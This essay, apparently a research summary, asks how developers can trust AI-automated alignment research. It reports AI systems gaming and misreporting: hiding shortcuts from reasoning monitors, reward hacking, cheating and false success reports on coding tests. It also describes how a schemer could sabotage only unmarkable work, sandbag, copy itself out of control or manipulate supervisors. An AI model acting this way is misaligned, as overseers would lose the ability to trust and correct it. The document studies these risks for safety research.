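Evidence about an AI's reasoning and motives could help where its behaviour is inconclusive. Carlsmith says that, in the extreme case, a tool that revealed what an AI was trying to do would give people strong evidence that it was doing its best, even if they couldn't judge the result. The AI's best might still not be good enough. Less powerful tools could at least rule out some kinds of deception.

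An older proposal, Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), uses "process" in a narrower sense. It recommends building AI systems out of steps that people understand, and supervising those steps instead of the final result. If a system were researching whether someone should take iron supplements, people would supervise how it searched for papers, judged each study's risk of bias and combined the findings. The proposal lists alignment research among the tasks where this would help, because waiting for outcomes is impractical or impossible.

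Carlsmith's "process" also includes the AI itself and how it was made, so its training, past behaviour and motives count as evidence. Someone could approve every step of the supplement review and still know little about any of these. Checking the steps is closer to what he calls scalable oversight, which he mostly treats as a way to evaluate output.

Ought also warned that developers can almost always improve a given measure of performance by training the whole system on its results, but that the system's individual steps then lose their meaning. An AI's written reasoning, or any other signal that people use to understand the AI, can lose its meaning in a similar way. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes between training on a signal and using it only to validate. Developers who train on a lie detector adjust the AI until the detector stops reacting. If they use the detector only to validate,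 they run it on an AI they have already trained and reject the AI if it fails.

Some made-up numbers show why this matters. Suppose that 20 of every 100 AIs produced by some training method are schemers, and that a detector flags 16 of them and never flags an honest AI. If developers reject those 16, 84 AIs pass, of which 4 (about 5%) are schemers. Suppose they instead train the 16 until the detector no longer flags them, and that this makes 4 of them honest but teaches the other 12 to evade detection. All 100 AIs now pass, and 16 of them are schemers (those 12 plus the 4 the detector originally missed).

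Validation is not completely safe either. If developers keep changing their training method until an AI passes, they may end up with one that produces AIs the detector can't catch. Carlsmith expects this to happen more slowly than it would if they trained on the detector, though he says he has no precise model of why. He also thinks training on some signals can be worthwhile if developers have enough others in reserve.

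*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Baker and colleagues had already found in 2025 that penalising bad intentions in written reasoning can hide reward hacking without removing it.

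The monitors that Chen and colleagues relied on to catch cheating in automated research would be much less useful if training had taught the AIs to leave signs of cheating out of their written reasoning.

Tools that examine a model's internal activity don't depend on what the model writes. But in his essay on safe motivations, Carlsmith worries that they may be too hard to make thorough enough to show that nothing important has been missed. Methods that aim to explain a model's workings in detail seemed to him very far from that goal. A highly capable AI might also think in concepts that people can't understand, which may limit the tools in principle. He still expects them to be useful, and hopes AI labour can improve them, because experiments make this kind of research easier to check.

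### Why scheming undermines the evidence

Developers can often expose an AI that is merely sycophantic by testing it where flattery or cheating actually earns a higher score, since it has every reason to do either. But a schemer, which secretly works against its overseers, may give up the higher score to keep their trust.

This invalidates the inference from the physics example. A schemer that knows which problems people can mark will answer levels 1 and 2 correctly and save any sabotage for level 3. An honest AI would get the same marks, so good marks don't help developers tell which one they have, and neither would good marks on more tests of the same kind. The superintelligent Bob's alibi is weak evidence for the same reason.

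Carlsmith discusses several responses. Researchers can study the ingredients of scheming, such as long-term goals and an AI's awareness of its own situation, without combining them in one model. They can also train a model to scheme and see which methods expose it, though a schemer made this way may be easier to correct than one that arose naturally. Or they can offer an AI a fake opportunity to seize power. He doesn't want to count on this, because a sufficiently capable AI may recognise the fake and wait for a real opportunity.

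He considers ruling out this kind of deception the hardest part of giving AIs safe motivations, and doubts that behavioural tests alone will be enough for advanced AIs that understand their situation. If the process-focused evidence isn't reliable when an AI is scheming, evaluators have to rely more on checking the research itself. He is more optimistic about this for empirical research than for conceptual research, where those checks are weakest.

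## Deciding how much weight each check can carry

How much an evaluator can rely on each kind of check depends mainly on whether people can judge the research by examining it and whether they have ruled out scheming. Carlsmith's answers can be arranged in a table.

| | People can check the output well | People cannot check the output well |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming ruled out | Review of the research can do most of the work. It has to catch honest mistakes, flattery and cheating. | Evidence about the AI has to carry the weight. |
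| Scheming not ruled out | Review has to carry the weight, and must also catch deliberate sabotage. | Neither check is reliable, so relying on the research is dangerous. |

Carlsmith thinks that getting alignment research from a scheming AI should scare people, even when they can check the output, and that developers on course to do this should first look for another plan, such as slowing down. If they go ahead, good review won't be enough, because reviewers can only check what the AI hands in, and a schemer can hold back its best work (known as sandbagging). It might also try to copy itself out of the company's control or manipulate its supervisors. Developers would need separate measures against all of these. Carlsmith would treat the arrangement as temporary, aiming to get enough research to rule out scheming from then on.

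Scientists' record of judging each other's work is also less reassuring when an AI may be scheming, because physicists and biologists have rarely had to review work by colleagues who were trying to sabotage it. Such an AI might do honest work on capabilities while sabotaging alignment research, so success in automating capabilities research would be weak evidence that alignment research can be automated too.

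In April 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming. He found it plausible that the first AIs to match top alignment researchers wouldn't be schemers either, especially if they arrived soon and resembled those models, but he didn't rule out scheming. In practice, both questions in the table are matters of degree, and the answers can differ from task to task. A developer might let a suspect AI run experiments that others can repeat, and reserve conceptual work for an AI it has more reason to trust.

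### Empirical research first

Most conceptual research falls in the right-hand column. Carlsmith's plan is to automate empirical research first, because experiments make it easier to judge, and then have the AI researchers test and improve the checks that conceptual research will need. People would then be building an AI that can do conceptual research without doing much of it themselves, which may sound circular. He compares this to automating physics, which wouldn't necessarily require the developers to do a lot of physics.

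Many of these tests would use questions with known answers, such as the held-out string theory results and the philosophical arguments with planted mistakes. If reviewers found 20 of 100 planted mistakes unaided and 60 with an AI's help (made-up numbers), the difference would measure how much the AI helped in a field with few agreed answers. Another experiment could have one AI argue for the right answer and another for the wrong one, to find out which forms of debate lead an uninformed judge to the truth. For futurism, Carlsmith suggests setting up a simulation of a simple civilisation, asking AIs to predict what will happen in it, and then running it to check their predictions. A real civilisation would be much more complicated.

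AI researchers could do similar work on process-focused checks, from large-scale behavioural testing to tools for examining a model's internals.

One LessWrong reader asked how a better understanding of AI behaviour would help anyone decide whether an untestable idea is a good contribution to alignment. It could help only indirectly, by giving people better reasons to trust or distrust an AI that had judged the idea.

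Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP won't require major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. But the argument that the MVP is safe will be partly conceptual. He hopes people can make that argument without much AI help, though he doesn't assume it.

### How errors survive without sabotage

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, published in May 2026, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute examine a plan much like Carlsmith's, in which each generation of AI helps research the safety of the next. The evidence from this research goes into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next AI is not scheming. They assume the first AI isn't scheming, and argue that the plan could still produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment.

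Training on reviewers' approval mostly removes the errors that reviewers notice. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors, of which reviewers catch 80 and miss 20. Training then eliminates 70 of the errors they would have caught and none of the others. Reviewers now find 10 errors instead of 80 and conclude that the work is much better. But they still miss 20 errors, which now make up two-thirds of the total.

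AIs may also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for, because a human researcher would be unlikely to make them. For instance, an AI might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. The volume of AI research also puts reviewers under pressure to work quickly, so they will miss more mistakes.

Errors in current models are often easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. They are concerned instead about later models and harder tasks. Other sciences have recovered from long-lived errors, as when physicists abandoned the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Alignment research may not be able to recover if an overoptimistic assessment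 leads a company to deploy a misaligned AI.

Training on easier tasks doesn't clearly solve the problem. Suppose developers want an AI to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest, but can't reliably judge such experiments. They could instead train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because they can mark those predictions. This is a training proxy, an easier task that they hope will teach the harder one. But if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the AI may only learn to predict the results of bad tests. Developers can't check for this by marking the experiments it designs, just as they can't mark the level 3 physics problems.

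Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. People could learn enough about generalisation to predict when a skill will carry over, or they could get better at judging the harder task, perhaps through scalable oversight. Carlsmith wants AI researchers to work on both, so the two sides largely agree about what needs doing and differ more in how confident they are that it will work.

### When sound papers add up to a false conclusion

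An assessment can also go wrong even when every paper in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next AI isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of why language models behave as they do, they may all be misleading for the same reason.

They give no figures, but some illustrative ones show how large the effect can be. Suppose each paper comes out "safe" with probability 0.8 if the AI is not scheming, and 0.4 if it is. An evaluator starts at even odds, and all ten papers come out "safe". If the papers are independent, each one doubles the odds that the AI isn't scheming:

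(0.8 / 0.4)¹⁰ = 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1

That leaves about a 0.1% chance of scheming.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared assumption is false, in which case every paper comes out "safe" with probability 0.8 whether or not the AI is scheming. The chance of ten "safe" results is then:

- If the AI is not scheming: 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107
- If the AI is scheming: (0.9 × 0.4¹⁰) + (0.1 × 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.011

The remaining chance of scheming is 0.011 / (0.011 + 0.107), or about 9%. That is roughly ninety times the first estimate, even though the papers are the same.

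Even if a hundred papers of the same kind came out "safe", the chance of scheming would still be about 9%, because almost all of it comes from the possibility that the assumption is false. Evidence that cut the doubt about the assumption from 10% to 1% would bring the chance of scheming down to about 1%. An evaluator who knows that the papers depend on the assumption can look for such evidence. An assumption that nobody has noticed is harder to deal with, and may be more likely when the AIs that wrote the papers share the same training.

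An evaluator could rely on a few key papers instead, but would then have to trust whoever chose them, which might be another AI. Existing scalable oversight methods aren't much help with this step either. Debate, for example, breaks a claim into parts that fit together by deduction, but a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on each other. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing new methods on sets of related forecasts, whose outcomes will eventually show whether the evidence was combined correctly.

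### A real assessment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of such an assessment. Its section on misalignment rests on eight claims, including that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience with earlier models and adversarially designed training, how it trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. These sources may not be independent. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If so, results for both the earlier and the current models could look too good. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is closer to the solar cell manufacturer's own auditor than to an independent one.

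Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

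Developers can't assume that an assessment based on a model's limited capabilities will hold for the next model. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If models keep improving, developers will need stronger evidence about alignment to support the same conclusion.

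### When people stop checking

Carlsmith says an alignment MVP doesn't imply handoff, because people may still supervise it. A commenter on LessWrong found this confusing, arguing that if the process still requires people, it isn't really automated, and developers can't turn computing power into research as fast as the plan seems to need. The commenter worried about an unintentional "shell game" over which work happens before the MVP and which happens after.

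Carlsmith replied that readers could treat the MVP as an AI that is ready for handoff, and that this would change little in his analysis. He had distinguished the two because people might still improve the safety or quality of the research after AIs reach expert level. They could review work as it appears and step in only when they find a problem, which wouldn't necessarily slow the AIs down. That is reasonable as long as reviewers can find problems as fast as the AIs produce work. If they can't, handoff has already happened in practice, even if people still sign off on every paper.

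An essay posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum argues that verification is the wrong goal for automating research on value alignment. It argues that an AI can take over the work of testing AIs for misalignment, because there is a standard to compare the results with. Specifying what counts as misalignment has no such standard, since general principles never settle every case and whoever applies them has to use discretion. According to the essay, people therefore have to decide whether they can trust an AI with the specification, much as scientists trust results they have no time to replicate.

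The essay proposes three conditions for that trust. The AI must be able to handle cases that its rules don't settle, it must do so predictably, and people must be able to find and correct its mistakes. The essay's argument is a good reason not to expect output checks to settle questions about values, but people still need evidence that an AI meets these conditions. The essay acknowledges that an AI that recognises tests can hide the source of its errors, and it leaves open how to measure discretion.

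### Greenblatt's tests for deference

In a February 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt describes how developers might gather that evidence. He uses "deference" to mean handing this work over to AIs, including letting them build their successors and make strategic decisions. He would defer to AIs only slightly more capable than the task requires, since he expects more capable ones to be harder to align and more likely to scheme.

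His strategy has three steps. Developers first deal with anything that would make behavioural tests highly misleading, such as scheming, tampering with the training data, or an AI that behaves differently because it is obviously in a test. They then build tests of both capability and alignment. Finally, they improve the AI's performance on those tests while trying not to overfit, which would produce an AI that does well on the tests but badly elsewhere. Most of the essay assumes that the first step has succeeded.

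He suggests several kinds of test:

- Developers could remove a well-understood field's later results from the training data and see whether AIs make sensible progress from its early, confused state. Greenblatt expects this to be the most thorough kind of test, but laborious to set up.
- They could give AIs real safety work, starting with smaller problems that people can judge.
- Narrower exams could check whether an AI reproduces human judgements on particular conceptual problems, or follows its guidelines in very unusual situations.
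- In a "honey pot", the AI gets an easy opportunity to do something it shouldn't, such as cheating for a high score.
- Some organisations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have conceptual research that they never published. Developers could see whether an AI reproduces or improves on it.
- An AI that has never trained on forecasting could get a huge amount of resources and the task of forecasting as well as possible. A good response might include training a copy of itself for the job.

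Greenblatt would also weaken the oversight during training and then judge the resulting AI with the best oversight available. If it behaves much worse than an AI trained under better oversight, that is a warning about real deference, where the AI's tasks will be beyond even the best oversight. Ideally, developers could plot how well alignment holds up as tasks get longer and harder to check, though he doubts the results will be so neat. To detect overfitting, they could tune the AI on one set of tests and evaluate it on a sufficiently different set.

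Greenblatt expects these checks to be useful for improving AIs, but he doesn't think they will provide high assurance. Some of the most important actions, such as building a smarter AI or lobbying a government, are too risky to include in a test. Many of the tests also depend on human judgement, which may be poor in the fields where developers most need it.

The length of the work worries him less. He suggests that a test could last a fifth as long as the AIs will be in charge. If they were in charge for five months and worked at 50 times human speed, a one-month test would cover about four years of work at a human pace. Developers would then only have to assume that good behaviour lasts five times as long as they had seen. The main difficulty is judging the results. When a project involves a lot of conceptual reasoning, checking it may not be much easier than doing it, so reviewers could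 need many months or even years to assess one month of the AIs' work. AI help might speed them up, but he is unsure that it would do so by a large factor in every field that matters.

If developers have to do all of this in a few months, Greenblatt thinks it will probably be "a huge mess", and he would much rather they had a few years. But if nobody can buy more time, he thinks deferring to AIs in a rush is probably the best option left. He tentatively guesses that AIs that start out good enough would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks from there, even with a lead of only about a month. If he is right, much of the danger lies in misjudging whether the AIs are good enough at the start.

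Developers don't have to hand everything over to AIs at once, though. Greenblatt suggests that if developers can't test whether AIs make good strategic decisions, people could keep making those decisions for a while and accept slower progress.
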